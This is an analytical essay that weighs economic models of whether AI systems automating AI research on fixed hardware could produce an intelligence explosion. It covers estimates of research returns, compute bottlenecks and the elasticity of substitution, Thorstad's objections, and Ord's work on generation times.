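The example ignores limits on compute and data, which could change the result completely. Whitfill and Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the condition for an explosion becomes much stricter if labour cannot replace compute. The end of the curve is also not credible, because with the same numbers software quality becomes infinite after 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months, less than two months after the tenfold point.

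The 17-month figure also depends on the individual values of λ and β, which are much harder to estimate from the data than their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, which is hard to believe if researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and *r* is still 1.39, each doubling takes 82 percent as long as the last, and the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months.

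On the other hand, the example starts from today's pace, but AI systems might do far more research than people do now as soon as they take over. Forethought guesses that with millions of AI researchers at work, software might double every month or two. If the first doubling took one month, a further tenfold speedup would take less than four months. However, the first such systems may need a lot of computing time. If one of them needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

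### Estimating *r* from papers and staff

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does any of the research. If software has improved at a steady rate, *r* is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software quality doubles every 9 months and research effort doubles every 12, *r* is 12/9, or about 1.3.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveyed the ways of doing this and warned that the results can be "highly uncertain or unreliable". Its best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program. As Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains, Stockfish's developers estimate how much each new version raises its chess rating. Erdil and his colleagues converted those gains into the equivalent in extra computing time, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers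 ran on proposed changes. They estimated an *r* of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold, though the true value could be above it.

For other kinds of software, they had only one average rate of improvement each, and they measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. The central estimates were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. None of these was above 1 by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result because the data are better, though chess programs are very different from language models.

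Anson Ho later made new estimates with Parker Whitfill, the critic of Ho's 2024 model. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the language model interval lies entirely, though barely, above the threshold of 1. Chan and colleagues took the λ and β in their example from this work.

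Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by one company's resources. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so the combined effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. If software improved threefold a year over the same period, *r* is about 0.95. This method includes compute in the effort and counting authors does not, so the two measure slightly different things. Still, a reasonable change of method moved the estimate across the threshold.

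In Forethought's report, Eth and Davidson start with the older estimates, mainly the 1.4 for computer vision, and raise them. Better post-training and faster ways of running a model multiply the gains from better training, which might increase *r* by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that efficiency measures miss might increase it by another factor of two. This gives a range of 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more compute for experiments every year, an advantage that researchers on fixed hardware would lack.

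Eth and Davidson's upward adjustments are judgements and may be too generous. If the number of people working on post-training grew faster than the number working on the rest, counting the gains from post-training without counting those people would overstate *r*. The final range is centred near the threshold, so it supports their conclusion that an explosion is plausible but doesn't show that one is likely.

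### What the data miss

AI researchers borrow heavily from neighbouring fields. For example, the transformer uses connections that let information skip a layer of the network, an idea that came largely from computer vision. Counting only language researchers leaves out the people who developed this idea.

The error can make the estimate of *r* too high or too low, because *r* depends on how fast effort grows. Suppose software quality quadruples while the number of language researchers doubles from 100 to 200, so *r* appears to be 2. If the field also relied on 100 outside researchers and their number stayed the same, total effort grew only 1.5-fold and the true *r* is about 3.4. If the number of outside researchers instead grew to 400, total effort tripled and *r* is about 1.3. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so estimates of *r* that count only company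 resources may be too low.

Output is even more uncertain than input, with estimates of yearly software progress ranging from twofold to fiftyfold. In the OpenAI calculation, *r* would be 0.6 with a twofold yearly gain, about 1.55 with a sixfold gain, and 2 with a tenfold gain. A single average rate also can't show whether progress is slowing down or speeding up.

Most of the estimates also measure the compute or data needed to train a system, but the research equation requires a measure of the compute needed to run one. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether *r* is similar for the two. They add that some past gains, such as the transformer's advantage over older designs, depended on growing training runs, which would make the historical *r* too high for fixed hardware.

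Even with perfect data, the equation might fail during an explosion. Economists have tested it mostly on quantities that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has seen what happens when the number of researchers rises a thousandfold in a short time. With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase would make progress about 16,000 times faster, and researchers would finish a year's work in 33 minutes. But some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and people or machines have to wait for experiments to finish. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an equation in which the current level of software limits how much extra researchers can add at any moment. It avoids this absurd result but is harder to estimate. (Toby Ord has also examined how the time between rounds of research affects such models.)

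This problem matters less early in an acceleration than late in it. If AI doubles or triples the effective research workforce, that increase is not far outside past experience, since OpenAI's staff more than doubled every year. But the equation's predictions for the last few weeks before it reaches infinity deserve almost no weight.

### More researchers or smarter ones?

The link between better software and more research effort, *E* = *kA*, is simple when the software only gets cheaper to run. But developers also use better training methods to make models smarter, and it is unclear how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that effort still rises in proportion to *A*, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

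If doubling the efficiency of training produces AI systems that do only 1.5 times as much useful research, the threshold for *r* rises from 1 to about 1.7, and the 1.39 in the 17-month example is no longer enough. If they do three times as much, an *r* of just over 0.63 is enough. The second case is possible because a huge number of mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would.

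Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a model around this difference. The usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and gives efficiency and capability separate roles. Efficiency is the amount of research that AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and people do the rest.

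AI has to become both more efficient and more capable for research to keep accelerating. If it only becomes more efficient, it does its own tasks faster, but the tasks that only people can do still limit the pace of research. If it only becomes more capable, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. How much the human tasks limit research depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises the maximum possible research output about sixfold. Tadepalli's model can produce an explosion even though people always keep some of the work, as long as their share shrinks fast enough.

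Efficiency and capability each have their own version of *r*, and both must be above 1. For capability, Tadepalli used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. That length has doubled every four to seven months. Combined with an assumption about how many research tasks are very long, this gives an *r* of 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, the estimate is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

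An explosion occurred in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, which suggests that a shortage of AI labour is more likely than a shortage of ability to prevent an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress affected the outcome more than any other input. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where it was slowest and in 85 percent of the fifth where it was fastest.

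The model behind the 49 percent figure leaves out the compute needed to run experiments and train new systems, so the figure is not an overall probability of an explosion on fixed hardware. If either requirement holds research back, the chance is lower. METR's tasks may also be easier to automate than the hardest parts of research, such as deciding which problem to work on.

### Thorstad's objection

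In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues on more general grounds that explosions of this kind are unlikely. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. People catch the fish near the surface first, and each later fish takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars that drug companies spent on research. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years from 1971 to 2014, but they had to increase their research effort enormously because its productivity fell eighteen-fold.

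Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with machines does not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem, not the researcher. Even a small decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

The chip record does refute one well-known argument for an explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that a roughly constant research effort doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, in line with the history of chips and software. In the research equation, steady growth from constant effort means that β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find and even a weak feedback loop explodes. Thorstad (2022) correctly replies, in the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that the effort was far from constant. The value of β for chips is therefore clearly above 0.

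But an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ, not that it be 0. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled between 21 and 22 times from 1971 to 2014. If the effort needed per doubling rose eighteen-fold over that period, it rose by about 14 percent with each doubling. That is well under the threshold of 100 percent, above which returns diminish too fast for an explosion. Thorstad's example therefore shows an eighteen-fold fall in productivity that was small next to a millionfold improvement in the product. It doesn't show that chips could have caused an explosion, since they did not design themselves and each generation needed new factories. Returns do diminish too fast in other fields, and Epoch AI cites an *r* of only about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole.

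Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI argued in a discussion under Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper that growth can be hyperbolic even when diminishing returns are strong. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle. He said they were one of the paper's five reasons for doubt, and that overcoming them would take a strong argument. Sevilla replied that standard growth models assume strong diminishing returns and still predict hyperbolic growth once AI can replace most human labour and people can turn output into more AI workers. Thorstad responded that those models concern the economy, while his paper is about a technological singularity, in which machines quickly become far more intelligent than people.

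Another of Thorstad's five reasons is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess ratings. Thorstad infers that exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. But chess ratings are a poor measure of growth in intelligence because the scale is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much better a system would be at AI research.

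Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long fast growth can last. Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by pointing out that Alan Turing was only modestly more able than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single moment early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Estimates of *r* have a similar weakness. They average over roughly a decade of past research, but the 17-month example assumes that *r* stays constant while software becomes hundreds of times better.

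Nobody expects *r* to stay above 1 forever, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Forethought argues that this limit is probably far above the level of the first systems able to automate AI research. Developers will probably train those systems with far more computation than a human brain uses before adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible. This comparison is a good reason to think that large improvements exist, but it is weak evidence of how much research it would take to find them.

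An early fall in *r* would make a large difference. In Chan and colleagues' example, if *r* dropped below 1 after four doublings, about a year in, software would by then be 16 times better and progress would peak at about three times today's pace. Thorstad argues against a much longer process, one that continues until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice.

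## Can research speed up if the computers used for experiments do not grow?

The research equation measures effort by the number of researchers, but researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method works just by thinking about it. They usually have to train one model with it and another without it, and compare them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the other 90 percent went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

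Suppose a company sets aside 100,000 chips for experiments, and each chip does 10^15 operations a second. Together they do about 3×10^27 operations a year. A thousand human researchers would have 100 chips each, but a million automated researchers would have one chip for every ten of them. However many researchers there are, the chips can run only about 3,000 experiments a year if each experiment uses 1 percent of the operations in a 10^26-operation training run. The automated researchers also run on chips, which can't be used for experiments at the same time.

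Whether this stops an acceleration depends on how well extra thought can make up for missing experiments.

### How far can thought replace compute?

Economists often describe a trade-off of this kind with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it is

*E* = [*γK*^ρ + (1 − *γ*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where *E* is research effort, *K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is the labour of people and AI systems, and *γ* is the weight on compute. The number ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. It is usually converted into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research effort. At exactly 1, the function becomes *E* = *K*^*γ* · *L*^(1−*γ*), which has no ceiling, though extra labour helps less and less.

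The table shows research effort as a multiple of today's when labour grows and compute doesn't, with equal weights on the two.

| Labour and compute are | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy substitutes (σ = 2) | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 |
| Partial substitutes (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Poor substitutes (σ = 0.71) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Strict complements (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

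In the third row, even infinite labour would raise effort only 5.7-fold. In the last row, every experiment needs one researcher, so adding more researchers would not raise effort.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, shows how the conditions for an explosion depend on σ. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, that *r* must be above 1. If σ is below 1, effort eventually hits the ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed human staff could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Progress can still speed up for a while when σ is below 1, but the speedup fades as ideas get harder to find.

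### A number borrowed from factories

Epoch AI researchers made the best-known version of this objection. They cited a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that σ is about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, close to the value in the third row of the table.

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economists' estimates of ρ tell us little about AI research. They range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a maximum speed-up of 2 to 100 times. Many come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates also tend to be higher when measured over longer periods, perhaps because firms need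 time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

These are good reasons to distrust the factory figure, but they don't provide a better one. Davidson bases his own estimate on the ceiling, which is the most that unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up today's progress using existing chips. He finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, where the ceiling is at least 32-fold. His view of the ceiling is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers.

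The calculation also gives labour and compute equal weight, which Davidson justifies by noting that companies are eager for more of both. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, the ceiling at a ρ of −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6. Davidson could keep his ceiling by moving ρ closer to 0, but then the function would add nothing to his initial judgement.

He concludes that compute is unlikely to block an explosion early on, because results for ρ between −0.2 and 0 differ little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That is too generous, because with equal weights and a thousand times the labour, research runs 32 times faster at a ρ of 0 but only 10 times faster at −0.2.

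### Does a strict bottleneck fit the history?

A commenter on the forum version of Davidson's essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, tested the bottleneck objection against the past. The compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that started the deep learning boom. Labour had grown by only three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper. The commenter thought this prediction was clearly false.

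The mismatch is large. If ρ is −0.4, the weights are equal in 2012, and compute then grows by a factor of 10^8 and labour by 10^3.5, a further 10 percent increase in compute would raise research effort by less than 0.2 percent. That gain would be too small for any company to buy chips for experiments.

Davidson accepted the criticism and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2 in this simple version of the model. Another commenter objected that compute had also become far cheaper relative to wages, so companies would have bought more of it per researcher anyway, unless compute and researchers were perfect complements. The useful evidence is how strongly companies responded to the change in relative price.

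The bottleneck argument is still plausible if the scarce input is experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which have become much more expensive as those runs have grown. Davidson guessed that the number of such experiments had stayed roughly level or fallen a little over the decade, while labour, adjusted for duplicated work and declining average quality, had grown perhaps tenfold. A roughly tenfold change in the ratio of labour to experiments is compatible with a ρ of −0.4. Experiments would have become scarcer relative to labour, but extra researchers would still be useful.

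### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the amount of research compute and its price.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies react to prices. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by using ten times as much compute per employee, σ is 1. If the company uses more than that, it is readily replacing labour with compute, and σ is above 1. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and compute easy substitutes.

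They then changed one assumption, replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier-size experiments it could run, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the case of strict complements.

The reversal comes from the price of an experiment. Suppose that calculations became ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grew a hundredfold. An experiment 1 percent the size of the largest run would then cost ten times more than before. In both versions of the model, companies spent the same growing share of their money on computing. In the first version, computing was getting cheaper, which suggests that companies were using it in place of labour. In the second, experiments were getting more expensive, which suggests that labour could not replace them.

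It is hard to say which version is right. The first uses somewhat better data. But if raw compute were the correct input, adding the size of the training runs to the regression should not have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely.

The data are too poor to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training compute, from a report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. Their estimates still hold if the true ratio was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over time. This is especially true of the second estimate, because assuming a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed.

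The first result is also less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest. Most of their checks gave results qualitatively similar to the main findings, as they say, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below the threshold, though not by a statistically significant margin. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

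### Cutting *r* to a third

Ho and Whitfill calculated the effect on *r* in the intermediate case, where σ is 1. This calculation requires compute's weight in the production function, which equals its share of spending if a company divides its money sensibly and buys in competitive markets. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 59 percent. Counting only research staff, and including their stock and a broader set of research costs, raises the share to about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill used the average, about two-thirds.

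Research effort is then

*E* = *K*^(2/3) · *L*^(1/3)

With AI doing the research on fixed chips, *K* stays constant and *L* rises in proportion to software quality *A*, so *E* rises only as *A*^(1/3). Each time the software gets twice as good, the company has twice as many researchers but only 26 percent more research effort. Substituting this into the research equation gives

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* ∝ *A*^(λ/3 − β)

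Progress accelerates only if λ/3 is larger than β, so *r* has to be above 3. Equivalently, we can divide *r* by three and keep the threshold at 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then become 0.4 to 0.63, which is below the threshold. The top of their interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07, which is just above it.

In the example that reached tenfold speed in 17 months, *r* falls from 1.39 to 0.46. If the first doubling of software quality still takes 4.5 months, the second takes 6.6 months instead of 3.4, and the third takes 9.6 instead of 2.6.

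This correction is a serious problem for the capability claim because it requires only that compute matter about as much as companies' budgets suggest, not that the inputs be strict complements. But it also assumes that better software never reduces the compute experiments need.

### Cheaper experiments

Davidson's main objection is to that assumption. He argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and that more efficient software lets them run more experiments on the same chips. If a company can train a model of a given ability with half the operations, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. When the software gets twice as good, both inputs then double, so research effort also doubles and the threshold for *r* returns to 1.

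With compute's weight at two-thirds and *r* at 1.39, progress accelerates if the company can run at least 1.5 times as many useful experiments each time software quality doubles. It slows down if the number of useful experiments does not increase.

The objection is that useful experiments may require more capable models as the company's best model improves. Better software makes test runs more effective, but it improves the best model by the same factor. If each test always uses 1 percent of the operations used for the best model, researchers can never run more tests on the same chips. To run more, they would have to keep testing on models of a fixed ability while the best model improves.

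Davidson argues that software progress should have slowed over the past ten years if near-frontier experiments were a true bottleneck. It did not slow, even though the number of these experiments fell because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The argument has some merit, but the number of experiments is a guess, and the large growth in the number of researchers could also have sustained progress. One commenter pointed out that a company whose training budget rises from $1 million to $100 million a model can still spend half that sum on 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the final run. Davidson replied that he thought training runs had grown faster than companies' chip supplies, but that he was not confident of this.

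### Learning from small experiments

If results from small models carried over reliably to large ones, waiting for chips would hardly slow research. The same computers could run 3 million experiments, instead of the 3,000 in the opening example, if each used a thousandth as much compute.

The record is mixed. Josephson (2025) argued in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that nobody could simply have scaled them up from smaller versions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy called this false, because researchers first developed the three largest advances on Josephson's list at tiny scale. The commenter granted that bigger experiments probably improved the versions in use today, but doubted that they improved them much.

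Both could be right about different stages of the work. The transformer beat the LSTM about sixfold in Gundlach's smallest comparisons, so a small experiment would have identified the better design but greatly underestimated its value. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small experiments can rule out most of the bad ideas with little compute, but researchers would still have to test the remaining ideas on large models, and a million researchers would produce many of them.

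### Choosing experiments better

Automated researchers could also waste less compute by planning each experiment more carefully, stopping it as soon as the result was clear, and making the code run faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

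A sixfold gain without any new chips would be large, but the figure is a guess by eight people, and the improvement can't go on indefinitely. If one experiment in ten currently teaches researchers something useful, choosing experiments perfectly would make research at most ten times as productive. After that, each advance would take more and more experiments as ideas got harder to find, while the number the company could run stayed fixed.

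Another commenter argued that good judgement about experiments comes from running them and goes out of date as the field moves on. Davidson replied that AI systems can pool their experience. If an advance takes 1,000 experiments, a human expert might take part in ten of them, while every copy of an AI system could learn from all 1,000. This could be a real advantage over human teams, although people also learn from their colleagues' results. Pooling experience lets researchers learn more from each experiment without increasing the number they can run.

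### Progress that needs little compute

Davidson's last reply is that AI companies don't depend on any single kind of research. They can improve the software that surrounds a model, gather better data or make existing code more efficient. If even one of these needs few large experiments, companies will direct their abundant AI labour to it. The production function assumes that the weakest part of research limits the whole, but Davidson thinks research may be closer to a set of alternatives of which only one has to work.

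Research on data could plausibly speed up without more computers for experiments. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, suggests that building better environments for reinforcement learning might be enough for an explosion in AI capability, though he does not know how far this could go. But some approaches that need little computing power offer only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, so it can become at most twice as efficient.

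They also show how overall progress can stall when AI improves only one part of a system. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they make it a million times more efficient, the other still uses as much compute as before, so the total falls only by about half. Progress would speed up temporarily, then return to the pace of whatever AI could not improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where checking takes many.

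### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

Fixed hardware limits the final training run as well as the experiments. If an innovation becomes useful only with more training compute than the company has, even clever researchers who think of it cannot benefit from it.

Past progress relied largely on innovations that work better in larger training runs. Forethought cites an early projection by Gundlach's team that efficiency at predicting text rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which a company can make only once.

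The true dependence on scale may be stronger. Gundlach's team treated mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one later study that found a 7-fold gain with 10^22 operations and another that found a 20-fold gain with 10^20. Both studies found that the gain keeps growing with compute, though they disagree about its size. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model too weak to succeed at a task produces no successes to reinforce. Epoch AI similarly suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

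In the opening example, each of the million automated researchers can use about 3×10^21 operations a year, too few for one experiment that needs 10^22. They could pool their compute, but then they would run no more large experiments than a thousand people could. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and James Tillman, discusses the same problem. Small experiments can also mislead researchers. Forethought's notes cite a paper which claims that filtering training data helps at small scale but hurts with enough compute, so researchers who tested only small models would adopt a method that made their best model worse.

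Scale is also part of the reason Davidson adjusts *r* downward. Each increase in hardware let researchers look for ideas at a new scale, where the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

An explosion is possible even if progress depends on scale. A company that automates research just after a large expansion of its data centres would start at a scale that people have barely explored, and Forethought notes that this scale might contain more good ideas than any before it. Researchers could also find methods that give large gains at the current scale, though Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more of them already.

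Even so, the two sides' estimates overlap. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Ho, who expects compute bottlenecks to be strong, gives about 15 percent for roughly the same event.

### Experiments that could decide the matter

The most direct test would be to assign compute budgets at random. A company could give some research teams ten times as many chips as others, vary team sizes independently, and measure how much each team improved a model. Ho and Whitfill proposed random compute budgets, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues say that trials varying both labour and compute would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour instead of people. It would be even cheaper for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice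 the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would give a good estimate of how much compute matters now, but a poor estimate of σ. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, doubling the number of researchers raises effort 1.23-fold when σ is 0.71, 1.26-fold when it is 1, and 1.30-fold when it is 2.5, and these results are too close for a manager to tell apart. With a hundred times as many researchers, effort rises 2.3-fold, 4.6-fold and 20-fold respectively. A company can't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents on a research problem while holding the compute for experiments constant. AI labour may therefore be the only practical way to see the difference, provided the agents are good enough to do the whole job.

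A trial would also have to judge each method on a large model. If teams with small budgets found methods that worked just as well at full scale, the bottleneck would look weak. If their methods failed there, or if only the teams with many chips found the good ones, it would look strong. Such a trial would help test whether experiments must grow with the frontier, the assumption that reversed Whitfill and Wu's result. But only a handful of companies could run it, because testing methods at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run.

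## How fast and how far could AI improve on fixed hardware?

The research equation behind the 17-month example is a large part of the case for expecting progress to speed up. But the example ends with software soon becoming infinitely good, which nobody believes would happen, so the equation must stop being a good guide at some point. It matters when that happens and how fast software would be improving by then, assuming that neither harder ideas nor a shortage of computers for experiments stops the feedback loop.

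### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

When AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, the research equation reduces to

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^(1+λ−β)

where *c* is a constant. If the exponent is exactly 1, software quality *A* grows exponentially, and if it is any higher, even 1.001, growth is hyperbolic. On a graph, a hyperbolic curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line, called an asymptote, and never gets past it.

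Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this jump from exponential growth straight to infinity comes from the choice of formula. (Ord calls the exponent *r*, but it is a different number from λ/β. Both are above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. With the λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 that Chan and colleagues use, both come to 1.39, but only because that β is so close to 1.)

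Other formulas, such as d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, give something in between. Here the growth rate is log *A*, which rises as *A* does, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential. If *A* starts at 2, it is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 3 × 10^16 after four. But *A* is still finite at every time, because the time needed to reach a given level grows with log log *A*, which increases extremely slowly but without limit. With *A*^2 in place of *A* log *A*, the later gains come so quickly that the time needed to reach any level stays below a fixed total.

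Only a narrow family of formulas behaves like *A* log *A*, but Ord gives them more than a brief mention because AI systems improve in rounds rather than continuously. Somebody has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before the system can help find the next improvement. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

### Rounds that take two years, and rounds that halve

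The table compares two imaginary AI systems. In the first, each round of improvement takes two years and squares the system's ability. The second comes from a model that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published in 1985. Solomonoff assumed that AI systems would take over the work of making computers faster. They run on those computers, so each doubling of speed halves the time they need for the next doubling. As Ord retells it, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months.

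| Rounds completed | Fixed rounds: year | Ability | Halving rounds: year | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 256 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 65,536 | 3.75 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | about 10^308 | 3.996 | 1,024 |

The first system gains far more in each round and grows faster than any exponential, but it completes only ten rounds in 20 years, so its total gain over that time is finite. The second system only doubles in each round, but it completes infinitely many rounds before the end of year 4, so it grows without limit in that time.

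Ord proves that an asymptote requires rounds that shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them take a finite total time, and ability that keeps rising past every level. The size of each gain hardly matters otherwise. If a system added one unit of ability per round and its rounds halved in length as Solomonoff's do, its ability would also become infinite by year 4. But if the rounds took 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the round number), the total time would grow without limit, even though each round was shorter than the last.

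The halving can't go on for long. In Solomonoff's model, the thirtieth round takes about a tenth of a second, and in that time the AI systems would have to design a new computer, build it and move onto it. On fixed hardware they would rewrite software instead, which is quicker but still takes time.

Suppose no round can be shorter than three months. Solomonoff's rounds then last 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and every later round also lasts 3 months. At the end of year 4 the computers are 32 times faster than at the start, instead of infinitely fast, and after that their speed grows 16-fold each year. Ord thinks a path like this is quite plausible for AI. Progress would start at an exponential rate set by human researchers, speed up as automation shortens the rounds, settle at a much faster exponential rate set by the shortest possible round, and then level off as software nears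 its limits.

It would be hard to tell whether growth was hyperbolic while it was happening. If an AI system improved by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, many people would think hyperbolic growth had begun. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, the system would be about 310 times better after a year, but its growth would have no asymptote. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which they could track more directly than "intelligence".

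Growth could still be fast and dangerous. Ord notes that even if AI only sped up research by a constant factor of ten, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Three-month training runs

The longest unavoidable wait is probably the training run, which can take three months or more. In the 17-month example, the third doubling of software quality takes only 2.6 months. If AI researchers can't benefit from better software until somebody has trained a new model with it, progress can't follow the smooth curve beyond about that point.

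The example can be recalculated with AI researchers that improve in steps. λ, β and the starting pace stay the same, but every three months a new model containing all the improvements found so far replaces the researchers. Software quality then takes about 27 months to rise 500-fold, instead of 17, and it never becomes infinite. This calculation still favors fast progress, because a model that takes three months to train can't easily include what researchers discover during those months.

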